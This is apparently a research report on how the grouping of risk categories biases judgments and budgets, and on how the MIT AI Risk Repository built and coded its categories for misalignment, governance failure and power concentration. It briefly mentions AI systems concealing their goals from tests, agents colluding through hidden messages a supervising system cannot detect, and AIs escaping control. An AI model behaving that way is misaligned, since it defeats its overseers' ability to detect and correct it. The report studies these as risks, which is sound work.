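The evidence that grouping changes what people do is stronger when they are dividing something up. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) described how workers saving for retirement tend to spread their contributions evenly over whatever funds their employer offers. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, give an example of how headings can affect the result. One firm's menu lists domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, while another's lists stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. Employees who put a third of their money under each heading hold two-thirds in stocks at the first firm and one-third at the second.

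Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, ran six studies of this tendency. In one, students at Duke University divided financial aid among families in different income brackets, and the researchers varied the brackets. Another covered donations to local and international charities, and a third covered choices of wine. People spread their money and choices over the groups the researchers presented.

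*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated these three studies with 607 Americans recruited online. For financial aid, the difference between group averages fell from 3.54 standard deviations in the original study to 2.12, which is still very large for a psychology study. For charities, it fell from 1.34 to 0.43. Grouping again influenced which wines people chose.

There is some reason to doubt the size of the financial aid effect. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the replication plan for Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), objected that the original researchers had used a statistical test unsuited to percentages and that this might explain the large effect. He also pointed out that Duke students might have thought their answers could affect aid at their own university, which online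 participants would have no reason to believe.

At least one related finding did not replicate. Fox and colleagues found that people choosing sweets from several bowls spread their choices over the bowls. Ding and Feldman report that a team led by Reichelson repeated the experiment with children and adults in 2017 and found no such effect.

#### A budget before and after a merger

Suppose a company has $12 million to spend on AI safeguards, and its risk register lists four risks: cyberattacks, misalignment, power concentration and governance failure. Managers with no strong view give each risk $3 million. The company then adopts a shorter catalogue that groups the last three under "governance failure". The managers divide the money evenly between the two remaining categories, and whoever receives the governance money divides it evenly among the three risks in that group. Cyberattacks now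 get $6 million, and the other three risks get $2 million each.

| Risk | Four lines | Two lines after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $3 million | $6 million |
| Misalignment | $3 million | $2 million |
| Power concentration | $3 million | $2 million |
| Governance failure, in the narrow sense | $3 million | $2 million |

Nobody has decided that cyberattacks now matter twice as much. Misalignment could also lose more than a third of its funding, or all of it if the people in charge of the governance budget think only of regulators and audits.

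The result depends on the merger creating categories with unequal numbers of risks. If the company had instead combined cyberattacks with misalignment as "technical risks", and the other two as "institutional risks", splitting the budget evenly between the categories and then within each one would still have given every risk $3 million. A partial effect is also more realistic than a complete one. Managers who moved halfway from the old budget to the new one would spend $4.5 million on cyberattacks and $2.5 million on each of the other risks.

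The four-line budget could be wrong too, because it also comes from spreading money evenly over headings that somebody else chose. If cyberattacks deserved half the money, the merger would have improved the budget by accident. A catalogue that divided misalignment into ten kinds could likewise lead people to spend far too much on it.

#### Choosing a single option

Grouping also affects people's choices when they can pick only one item, which a tendency to spread choices evenly across categories cannot explain. Tannenbaum and colleagues gave 299 online participants menus of six items, with three listed individually and the other three together on one line. Participants wrote down the item they wanted, and some of them received it. Across four kinds of menu, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose one of a set of three items when each had its own line than when all three shared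 one. For example, 85% chose an animal charity when the animal charities were listed separately, compared with 53% when they shared a line.

Several studies supported the explanation that people take the layout as a clue to what others usually choose. An earlier study tested whether separate items attract more attention. If they did, people choosing among unpleasant options should avoid the separate ones, but the study did not support that prediction.

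Readers of a risk catalogue might make the same inference. If a well-known catalogue lists six kinds of cyberattack but mentions misalignment only as an example of governance failure, a manager could reasonably conclude that most companies worry about cyberattacks. That would be a mistake if the compilers chose their headings only to shorten the list, rather than to reflect importance.

### Whether expertise helps

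Expertise seems to reduce these effects without removing them, as with the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment. In another fault-tree study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen found that the bias towards equal probabilities was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but they also found it in top experts in decision analysis, whose profession designs such assessments.

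The evidence on allocation is less consistent. Fox and colleagues reported that the way wines were grouped had less influence on experienced wine drinkers, but Li did not find this. Cohen had questioned measuring experience by the number of bottles people drank, so Li's result may be weak evidence about real expertise.

Ding and Feldman describe work by Feng and colleagues (2020) in which people selected job applicants from a pool grouped by gender, nationality or university. They chose applicants who varied more on whichever attribute defined the groups, and so did experienced human resources professionals. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) studied firms that use money from successful divisions to support weak ones. They argue that this partly reflects a more general tendency to allocate money evenly, in addition to the conflicts of interest between headquarters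 and divisions that earlier researchers had blamed.

### From the laboratory to an AI risk register

No published experiment appears to have regrouped AI risks and measured how people then judged or funded them. There also seems to be no published experiment on grouping that used professional risk managers as participants. The closest participants were decision analysts, who assessed probabilities but did not manage a safety budget.

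The experiments on dividing money probably transfer best to real organisations. NIST describes senior managers setting spending for each type of risk, and when the total is fixed, this closely resembles the laboratory task. But companies already have last year's budget, existing contracts, and risk owners who will object if they lose their funding. Most of the experiments record one person's answer on one occasion, with little or nothing at stake, so they probably overstate how much changing the headings would shift an established budget.

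Experiments on probability judgements apply less directly to risk registers. In the task that Fox and Clemen studied, the answers have to add up to 100%. Staff who fill in a risk register usually rate each risk separately, so raising one rating doesn't require lowering another, and the bias towards giving each of *n* risks a probability of 1/*n* may be weaker. Support theory suggests that if staff rate three parts of a category separately and somebody then adds up the exposures, the total may well exceed what they would have given for the category as a whole. An enterprise-level summary could therefore make a risk look larger just because the register divides it more finely.

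Grouping may affect judgements of catastrophic AI risks more than judgements of weather or wine, because people are less inclined to treat the listed categories equally when they know more about the subject. Forecasters can look up past temperatures, but there is no record of AI takeovers to consult. Specialists know a good deal about how models behave in tests, but that is not the same as knowing how often a test result leads to disaster.

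A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give risk managers at AI companies the same entries, randomly assigned to appear under separate or merged headings, and ask them to divide a fixed safety budget. A third group should see the merged heading with its subcategories listed. If this group divided the budget as the separate-headings group did, compilers could worry much less about using broad headings. Extra detail made little difference in the fault-tree results, however, which gives some reason to doubt that the two groups would match.

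## How the MIT AI Risk Repository built and revised its categories

Headings can change how people judge risks and divide money between them, so it matters how compilers choose them. For the MIT repository, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) includes the list of categories after each round of revision, along with a log of changes and some of the reasons for them.

The compilers created misalignment and governance failure as separate categories in the same round, put them in different parts of the scheme, and never merged them. Power concentration shares a label with a milder problem, the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

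### A starting point made for language models

The project began as a response to inconsistent terminology. Slattery and colleagues observe that different taxonomies use a word such as "privacy" for different harms, and that taxonomies of "existential" risk vary considerably in what they contain. Psychologists call this the jingle-jangle problem, in which one word names several things or several words name one thing. A common set of categories should help people compare documents, but it also puts one name on entries from dozens of sources, so it can reproduce the problem on a larger scale.

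The compilers used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code entries using the published framework that best suits their material. They look for themes among the entries that don't fit, add or change categories to hold them, and code more entries until the categories no longer need changing. This is quicker than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework becomes a "lens" for everything that follows and may not match what the original writers had in mind.

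The MIT team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It was among the most cited and most comprehensive frameworks the team had found, and Weidinger and colleagues had already refined it over several papers. It lists 20 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It has no category for misalignment or governance failure. The risk closest to power concentration is unequal access to the benefits of language models.

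Many source documents sort risks by how they arise rather than by the harm they do, and the compilers could not fit both kinds into one list. For example, "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes a cause that could lead to almost any harm. The compilers therefore built a separate causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The seven domains and their subdomains are meant for hazards and harms. Governance failure fits poorly among them because in a bow-tie diagram it is usually a weak barrier rather than a hazard or harm.

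### Three rounds of coding

One author coded 100 entries with the Weidinger scheme and discussed the results with a colleague. The same author then coded another 100, rechecked the earlier ones, and coded the remaining 577. The table follows every subcategory through the first two rounds, with some labels shortened. The log describes additions and renamings but does not itemise mergers, so the mergers in the table come from comparing the lists.

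| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | After 100 entries | After 200 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; stereotypes from implying a system's gender or ethnicity | Stereotypes, unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Exclusionary norms | Misrepresentation and exclusion | Merged into the line above |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Offensive content | Exposure to toxic content |
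| Lower performance for some languages and groups | Same | Unequal performance across groups |
| Leaking private information; inferring private information | Compromising privacy by leaking or inferring information | Same |
| None | AI system security compromised by vulnerability or attacks | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| False or misleading information; material harm from it | Generating or spreading false information | False or misleading information |
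| None | Pollution of information ecosystem | Same |
| Cheaper disinformation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Disinformation and manipulation at scale | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
| Code for cyber threats | Cyberattacks, weapon development, or mass harm | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Same | Same |
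| Overreliance on humanlike systems; exploiting users' trust; nudging and deception | Overreliance, unsafe use, and loss of social connection | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| None | Delegating essential decisions to AI | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Disparate access to benefits | Unfair distribution of benefits | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| Inequality and effects on job quality | Same | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
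| Undermining creative economies | Undermining the value of human effort | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Environmental harms | Environmental damage | Environmental harm |
| None | Race dynamics and competitive pressure | Competitive dynamics |
| None | Governance failure | Same |
| None | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Same |
| None | AI failure from lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness |
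| None | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Same |
| None | AI sentience and rights | AI welfare and rights |
| None | Lethal autonomous weapons | No line of its own |

Most of the changes to the categories came from the first 100 entries. The compilers merged the original 20 subcategories into 14 and added ten new ones, for a total of 24. Five of the ten went into a new seventh domain for the safety and capability of AI systems, because the entries that fit no existing category were most often about safety failures and security weaknesses.

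After the next 100 entries, the total fell to 22. Most of the renaming at this stage happened because the labels described chatbots that produce text, whereas many source documents concerned other kinds of AI, including artificial general intelligence. Surveillance, which had disappeared from the labels in the first round, came back. The log is imperfect, since it lists AI welfare as new in this round even though "AI sentience and rights" already appears in the earlier list.

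The last 577 entries, about three-quarters of the total, led to only one structural change, which split a subcategory in two and brought the number of subcategories to 23. This is decent evidence that the scheme could cover what the documents contained, though it would be stronger if someone other than the main coder had judged the fit.

The compilers also wrote the subcategories' short definitions at this stage, after the coding. For inherited categories, the coder could rely on Weidinger and colleagues' descriptions. Governance failure and misalignment had no such descriptions, so their definitions partly summarise the entries the coder had already assigned to them. This is normal when researchers develop themes from data, but it means the coder could not have used those definitions to exclude borderline entries.

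### How the catastrophic risks got their labels

Some entries fitted one of Weidinger and colleagues' broad areas but none of the subcategories inside it. Slattery and colleagues looked for themes among these entries and turned the main ones into new subcategories, including governance failure and race dynamics. In describing the entries, they write of "competitive dynamics or other failures of governance", which makes racing sound like one kind of governance failure, but in this case they gave each its own subcategory.

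The power concentration category developed in stages from Weidinger and colleagues' category for people who could not benefit from language models because they lacked the hardware, software or skills. The first revision dropped those causes and left "unfair distribution of benefits". The next revision added "power centralization" before that phrase. The log contains no specific reason for this addition, and the general aim of covering more kinds of AI does not explain it.

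The compilers widened an existing category. This was not a merger in the sense used earlier, because power concentration had never had its own entry. The result is still very broad. Slattery and colleagues' detailed description of the subdomain includes paywalls and poor internet access, but also surveillance, the loss of checks on power, and a totalitarian regime that might be extremely difficult to dismantle. Cheaper access to AI would help with the paywalls but do nothing about the regime, and it is hard to think of a safeguard that would address both.

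The short definition emphasizes inequality, the milder problem. It describes power and resources gathering in certain groups, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality." An executive who builds secret loyalties into his company's models to stage a coup would fit the label, but inequality poorly describes the harm he would do.

Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight, had their own line under AI system safety for one round. When that line disappeared, the label for cyberattacks and weapons changed from "weapon development" to "weapon development or use", and its final definition includes them as an example. Autonomous weapons had therefore moved from the safety domain to the malicious actors domain.

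The log does not explain the move, but Slattery and colleagues give a reason elsewhere. They accept that such weapons can fail unintentionally, through poor robustness or loss of control, but they think the risk usually comes from deliberate decisions by the people who control the weapons. That is a reasonable default for a coder who must choose one category. So if a source lists "autonomous weapons" without further detail, the entry will probably be classified as a misuse risk, even if the source's writers were mainly worried about a weapon that no one could call back.

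**Misalignment**, by contrast, became more distinct. Until the third round, "AI pursuing its own goals" covered both a system's behavior and its abilities, such as persuading people or obtaining weapons. The compilers then moved the abilities into a new subcategory, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between capability and propensity. A company can test a fully cooperative model for capability, but may have to detect concealment to test for propensity.

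The boundary between misalignment and dangerous capabilities is less firm than the two labels make it seem. In the paper, misaligned behaviour "may result in" an AI system using dangerous capabilities to seek power. On the repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, misaligned behaviour "may result from" the use of those capabilities, which reverses cause and effect. The change is probably a slip, but a coder who followed the public wording would have more reason to file an entry about deceptive ability under misalignment.

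Loss of control never became a category under that name. Chin's 2025 paper on catastrophic risks, which the repository later added, shows where such entries go. It covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; environmental risk; geopolitical risk; and the sudden and gradual forms of loss of control. Its entries fall into five subdomains. Three cover weapons, environmental harm and competition, which leaves "AI pursuing its own goals" and "loss of human agency and autonomy" for the two forms of loss of control. The sudden form almost certainly went under "AI pursuing its own goals". The repository therefore separates two risks that need different mitigations, but someone who looks only under misalignment will miss the gradual one.

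### Rules for coding an entry

The compilers extract each risk as its source presents it and try not to infer what the writers meant. When the source is vague, the risk's classification will therefore be vague too, or will rest on a single word.

One reviewer codes each entry and discusses it with the team where that seems useful. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), one person has extracted and coded the new entries since the second version and flagged unclear ones for the others. Colleagues may therefore never review an entry that the coder finds clear, even if one of them would have read it differently.

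Under the single-code rule, the coder picks the most relevant subdomain, although Slattery and colleagues say the domains are not mutually exclusive. Their example, AI-generated disinformation, belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors, but a single domain code doesn't show that overlap. The causal taxonomy instead codes a risk that can arise both before and after deployment as "Other", so the reader can at least see that neither option was right by itself.

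The compilers also discarded 87 entries that did not meet their definition of an AI risk, which is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. One was "Governance - Regulation", which names a subject without saying what could go wrong. Discarding such entries keeps the governance-failure category slightly smaller, since a loosely worded heading about regulation would probably have been placed there. Of the 1,612 entries in the March 2025 edition of the paper, another 135 lacked enough information for causal coding, which left 1,390 with causal codes.

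The compilers do not appear to have removed near-duplicates across documents. The repository includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and both the interim and full versions of the first international AI safety report. No distinct risk has been lost by being mistaken for a repeat. But a category's share of entries partly reflects how often the same teams publish, so it is a poor guide to how many different risks the category contains.

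The weakest part of the method is reliability. In a test of which articles to include, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23. They later checked a tenth of the full texts in duplicate and agreed on all of them. No comparable test exists for the codes assigned to entries, and nobody has formally checked whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. The closest evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who found that a language model's labels matched the repository's 83% of the time, but they compared only the seven domains. Agreement would probably be lower for subdomains, including the choice between governance failure and power centralization.

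### Four public versions

The three rounds of coding produced the first public version, released in August 2024. Later versions added documents and entries but only one new subdomain.

| Version | Documents added | Total documents | New entries as announced | Total entries given | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 | 777 in the coding log | 23 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
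| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 | 1,725 | 24 |

The document counts add up exactly, but the announced additions come to about 1,870 entries, 145 more than the paper's total. The mismatch is clearest in the last step, where the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announces about 200 new entries but the totals in successive editions of the paper differ by 113. The same announcement gives the size of the database as over 1,700 entries in one place and over 1,600 from 65 documents in another. The lower figures match the previous version, so somebody probably forgot to update a standard paragraph.

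In an index for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists December 2025 as the latest version of the repository and recommends checking the linked pages before giving exact counts, but those pages give different totals. The paper's total of 1,725 is the best one to use because it is exact and the paper's document count matches the history.

#### The subdomain for multi-agent risks

At the end of 2024, the compilers described adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for the following year. By March 2025 they had added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. It covers AI systems that may be safe individually but become dangerous together because they fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude, for example by exchanging hidden messages that a supervising system cannot detect.

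The change log stops before this addition, so the reason for it must be inferred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, was one of nine documents added in that version, and all of its coded entries are in the new subdomain. The compilers probably found a large group of entries that fit no existing subdomain well and created one for them, as they had done for governance failure.

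Five documents now have entries in the subdomain for multi-agent risks, and all five were added to the repository in its third or fourth version. None of the first 56 documents has an entry there. Perhaps none of them described a risk of this kind, or perhaps nobody recoded the older entries after the subdomain was created, in which case some multi-agent risks are still under their earlier headings. Anyone comparing the number of such risks over time would first need to check which explanation is correct, because an apparent rise in concern could simply result from adding the subdomain.

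### Recovering the distinctions

The repository grew by adding entries, so any blurring of risks is in the category labels, and a reader can undo it. The database links each entry to its source, with supporting quotes and page numbers, and anyone may copy all of it. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" holds about 4% of the entries, or roughly 70. In a day or two, one person could read them all and separate the entries about seizures of power from those about problems of access.

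Using the causal codes is quicker but rougher. About 35% of the entries in that subdomain are coded as intentional, which should include a planned coup, and 33% as unintentional, which should include a gap in access that nobody chose.

The remaining 31% are "Other", where the compilers did merge codes. Their draft of the causal taxonomy had one code for risks that could be either intended or unintended and another for risks whose source left the matter unclear. They later cut every question to three options because this was simpler and most of the clearly described risks needed only the two main ones. "Other" now covers both cases, which loses information about power concentration. A reader has to go back to the original text to tell whether a company first gained its lead in AI by accident and then deliberately defended it, or whether the source doesn't cover how the lead began.

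Subdomain 4.2 of the MIT AI Risk Repository covers cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud and scams on the public page, so searching by name is more reliable than searching by number.

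## What the MIT repository's "governance failure" category contains

Separate headings for misalignment, power concentration and governance failure are useful only if the entries under them describe different things. Readers can check this using the codes that Slattery and colleagues assigned to each entry.

### What the entries describe

Slattery and colleagues trace governance failure to three problems. Liability is hard to assign when an AI system causes harm. Lawmaking moves more slowly than AI development. Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, which makes it hard to write rules that address the real dangers.

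PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MIT's records alongside cybersecurity data, counts 56 entries in the category and lists 50 of them by source. Half of those 50 come from two documents. Sixteen are from a 2024 catalogue that Gipiškis and colleagues compiled to support technical standards for general-purpose AI, and nine are from IBM's catalogue, which Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Risk Atlas*. Another seven are from *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which treats governance failures and loss of control as separate dangers.

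Some entries fit the label. PromptRiskDB's *Governance* reproduces one about corporations, universities and governments that find it hard to govern generative AI. Others are about testing. PromptRiskDB's *Benchmark Limitations (Insufficient benchmarks for AI safety evaluation)* describes how researchers have better tests of what AI systems can do than of whether they are safe, so harmful behaviour can go unnoticed. Entries like this are common, and "Model Evaluations" is the most frequent category name across all 56 entries.

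In a bow-tie diagram, a poor safety test is a weak barrier, so it can defensibly be classed as a governance failure. But fixing it requires researchers to write better tests, which is different work from passing a liability law. The category therefore mixes research problems with legal ones even before anyone merges other risks into it. Safety tests are also one of the main ways to catch a misaligned model, so someone who searched the misalignment entries for reasons why developers might fail to catch one would miss this entry.

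### Who or what causes each risk

The table gives the share of entries with each causal code. "Other" covers everything mixed or unclear. Some groups of three add up to 99% because of rounding.

| Code | Governance failure | Misalignment | Power centralization | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by humans | 55% | 8% | 69% | 38% |
| Caused by AI | 17% | 74% | 6% | 42% |
| Other cause | 28% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
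| Intended | 3% | 52% | 35% | 35% |
| Unintended | 53% | 14% | 33% | 35% |
| Other intent | 43% | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 40% | 18% | 4% | 13% |
| After deployment | 28% | 33% | 49% | 62% |
| Other timing | 33% | 48% | 47% | 25% |

In 51% of misalignment entries, an AI system causes the harm and the harm is classed as intended. The MIT AI Risk Initiative defines an intended risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to the AI system, even though developers do not intend a misaligned system's goals. The most common combination is a human causing an intended outcome under power centralization, at 35%, and a human causing an unintended outcome under governance failure, at 34%.

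These are substantial differences, and they fit the different safeguards that the three risks call for.

Slattery and colleagues describe governance failure as a risk that writers attribute to both intentional and unintentional action, though only about two entries attribute it to intentional action.

#### How much weight the codes can bear

Some of the contrast follows from how the categories are defined. A coder files an entry under misalignment mainly because it describes an AI system pursuing its own goals, so the cause will nearly always be coded as the AI rather than a human. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks. The codes for intent and timing are more informative because the category definitions don't determine them so directly.

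The codes record how writers present a risk, not how often it happens or what would cause it. If every writer had the same mistaken view of misalignment, the table would reproduce that mistake. Because one person coded each entry, some of the pattern may also come from that person's habits. Occasional coding errors could not produce the gap of 47 percentage points between the human shares for misalignment and governance failure, but a consistent way of reading vague entries could widen or narrow it.

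The code "caused by humans" is also broad. It covers both an executive who plans a coup and an official who neglects to inspect the executive's company, so the two categories with mostly human causes are less alike than they appear in the first row of the table.

The timing figures for governance failure are the least reliable. Slattery and colleagues point out that governance failure is the only subdomain whose risks arise mainly before deployment, but all the pre-deployment entries in PromptRiskDB's list come from two documents.

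| Source of the entries listed | Before deployment | After deployment | Other timing | Not coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The other 15 documents | 0 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

The 40% mostly reflects how two long catalogues, one by Gipiškis and colleagues and one by IBM, split pre-release problems, such as poor testing, into many small entries. Without these catalogues, the category's most distinctive feature would disappear from the list. The figure does not reflect a general view that governance fails early in an AI system's life.

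### A hypothetical merger

Suppose a compiler put all three categories under one label. Governance failure, misalignment and power centralization make up 4%, 7% and 4% of the repository's entries. The share of human causes in the merged category is the average of the three shares, weighted by those figures:

(4 × 55 + 7 × 8 + 4 × 69) / 15 = 36.8%

The same calculation for every code gives the middle column below.

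| Code | Merged category | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by humans | 37% | 38% |
| Caused by AI | 41% | 42% |
| Other cause | 23% | 20% |
| Intended | 34% | 35% |
| Unintended | 29% | 35% |
| Other intent | 36% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 20% | 13% |
| After deployment | 36% | 62% |
| Other timing | 44% | 25% |

The merged category barely differs from the repository as a whole in who causes the risks, so knowing that an entry has the merged label barely helps a reader predict who causes that risk.

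The weights are rounded, so 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. Depending on the unrounded weights, the human share could range from 34% to 39% and the AI share from 38% to 44%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Adding "loss of human agency and autonomy", the subdomain that covers gradual loss of control, doesn't change it either, as the split would be 35% human, 38% AI and 27% other.

Another way to measure the loss is by how often someone could correctly guess an entry's code from its label. With separate labels, the best guess about cause is "AI" for misalignment and "human" for power centralization and governance failure, which would be right 68% of the time. With the merged label, the best guess is "AI" for everything, which would be right 41% of the time. For intent, the success rate falls from 48% to 36%. For timing, it falls only from 46% to 44%, because even the separate labels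 are poor predictors of when a risk arises.

The close match with the whole repository is partly luck. Mixing unlike groups pulls their average towards the middle, but not necessarily this close to the repository's average, and for timing the two aren't close. The repository's average also changes as the compilers add documents. An earlier version, reported by MIT Sloan, attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to humans. The fall in the success rate doesn't depend on this comparison, so it is the better measure of what would be lost by merging.

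The merged label would still carry some information, but only when cause and intent are read together. Harm that AI systems cause intentionally would make up about 24% of the merged category, compared with less than a tenth of the repository. Harm that humans cause intentionally would make up 11%, compared with 23%. An entry with the merged label would therefore be more likely than a typical entry in the repository to involve an AI system acting on its own goals. A manager could do little with this information, because unintended harm by humans would account for another 16% of the entries and would need quite different safeguards.

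Most of the loss comes from including misalignment. If the compiler merged only governance failure and power centralization, "human" would remain the best guess for every entry and would be right as often as before. But the merged category would no longer show the difference in intent. An organisation that expects carelessness writes clearer procedures, which won't stop someone determined to get round them.

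### Where two papers on catastrophic risk ended up

Averages can't show whether a particular loss-of-control risk was classified under governance failure. Two well-known papers on catastrophic risk are good test cases because both have entries there.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. Chin lists the six resulting types: diffusion of responsibility, effects that are "bigger than expected", effects that are "worse than expected", willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

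*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, has four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

The repository spreads Critch and Russell's entries over four subdomains and those of Hendrycks and colleagues over six. Readers can match most of the risks to a subdomain because Slattery and colleagues cite the two papers for particular points when describing the subdomains.

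| Paper | Risk in the paper | Probable subdomain | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Cited there for terrorism and disruption of law enforcement |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponization | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Closest subject |
| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference | Competitive dynamics | Cited there for companies that pursue profit and let others bear the harm |
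| Critch and Russell | Bigger or worse than expected | Lack of capability or robustness | Cited there for lab leaks and addictive products |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | Governance failure | Elimination |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Disinformation; weapons; power centralization | Cited there for disinformation, bioweapons and oppression |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Competitive dynamics | Cited there for market pressure and arms races |
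| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Cited there for training problems and drifting goals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risks | Governance failure | Elimination |

#### Critch and Russell

The repository puts none of Critch and Russell's entries under misalignment, although their paper covers risks up to human extinction. This is probably because they sort risks by who is responsible, and the repository's coders follow the source's framing. A paper can therefore be entirely about AI catastrophe and add nothing to the misalignment count.

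PromptRiskDB lists one entry from the paper under governance failure. The coder marked it as unintended, with no single time of occurrence. That coding fits diffusion of responsibility, where many people contribute to a harm and no one in particular is accountable for it.

Critch and Russell illustrate their types with stories, some about many AI systems interacting in ways that nobody anticipated. Those stories are close to gradual loss of control. If diffusion of responsibility is the right match, the governance-failure category contains at least one risk that another compiler could reasonably have called loss of control. The stories probably don't have their own entries, because the compilers extracted the names and descriptions of categories rather than the examples.

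This is the clearest sign of blurring in the governance-failure category, but it is a small one, since it concerns only one of 56 entries and the match was inferred by elimination. It could still matter to someone choosing safeguards. "Governance failure" suggests a missing law or a weak regulator. If the danger is that many companies' systems interact badly, a new liability rule won't be enough, because somebody also has to study the interactions.

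#### Hendrycks and colleagues

By contrast, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues has a category for AI systems that escape control. The repository probably put this category under misalignment, and so kept the sudden form of loss of control out of governance failure.

Their one governance-failure entry almost certainly comes from organizational risks. *Risks from AI overview summary* describes these as catastrophic accidents at organisations that develop advanced AI, particularly those that put profit before safety. For example, someone might leak or steal a model, or a company might spend too little on safety research. The summary suggests a better safety culture, rigorous audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. All of this fits a definition of governance failure that includes internal oversight, but the repository's short definition mentions regulation first,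 and most readers will probably think of governments.

PromptRiskDB's *Organizational Factors can Reduce the Chances of Catastrophe* reproduces one related passage and marks it as excluded from the scheme. The passage describes how organisations that run nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers avoid disasters by paying attention to procedures, structure and human error. The coder presumably left it out because it describes success rather than a risk. That is consistent with the compilers' rules, but the passage contains the paper's reasons for thinking that organisations matter, so someone choosing a safeguard would have to go back to the paper for them.

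Gradual loss of control is harder to find in the repository. Hendrycks and colleagues include it in the AI race, where competition pushes people to hand control to AI systems. The repository lists none of their entries under "loss of human agency and autonomy", where it probably put Chin's gradual loss of control, so their version is most likely under competitive dynamics.

Three papers describe something close to gradual loss of control, and the repository probably scatters it across three subdomains rather than merging it into one: loss of human agency for Chin, competitive dynamics for Hendrycks and colleagues, and governance failure for Critch and Russell. Each choice is reasonable for the paper concerned, but a manager who opened only one of those subdomains could easily mistake part of the literature for the whole.

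### Which documents leave out misalignment

If writers used governance failure as a substitute for misalignment, documents that include one should tend to leave out the other. Slattery and colleagues' table lists the subdomains coded for each document, so the overlap can be counted. Of the 74 documents, 72 have at least one subdomain code.

| | Includes misalignment | Does not include misalignment |
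|---|---|---|
| Includes governance failure | 13 | 7 |
| Does not include governance failure | 22 | 30 |

Of the documents that include governance failure, 65% also include misalignment, compared with 42% of the rest. A gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten. It may also arise because documents that cover many risks are more likely to include any given pair. For example, Gipiškis and colleagues cover 20 of the 24 subdomains. Still, the count doesn't support the idea that writers generally replace misalignment with governance failure.

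Documents often discuss misalignment without listing governance failure as a risk. The 22 that do so include technical surveys of alignment and both editions of the first international AI safety report. This doesn't mean that the writers thought governance was working well, since a document can discuss regulators at length without listing their failure as a risk.

Of the seven documents with governance failure but not misalignment, four also include power centralization: a report on generative AI from the privacy group EPIC, an article on ChatGPT by Nah and colleagues, a report by the insurer Allianz, and a paper on robots and other embodied AI by Perlo and colleagues. The other three include neither misalignment nor power centralization. They are Critch and Russell's paper, a 2020 article on AI in public administration by Wirtz and colleagues, and IBM's atlas.

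#### IBM's atlas

IBM's atlas is the most important case for organisations because it is meant for practical use. Bagehorn and colleagues present it as a way to help people put AI governance into practice when existing taxonomies do not work together. It also covers 16 subdomains, and only three of the 74 documents cover more.

The atlas has no entries under misalignment, power centralization or dangerous capabilities, or under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A company that built its risk register from the atlas alone could have nine lines about governance and none about a model that hides its goals or an executive who makes a model secretly loyal to him. Its managers might reasonably think the register was complete because it lists so many other risks.

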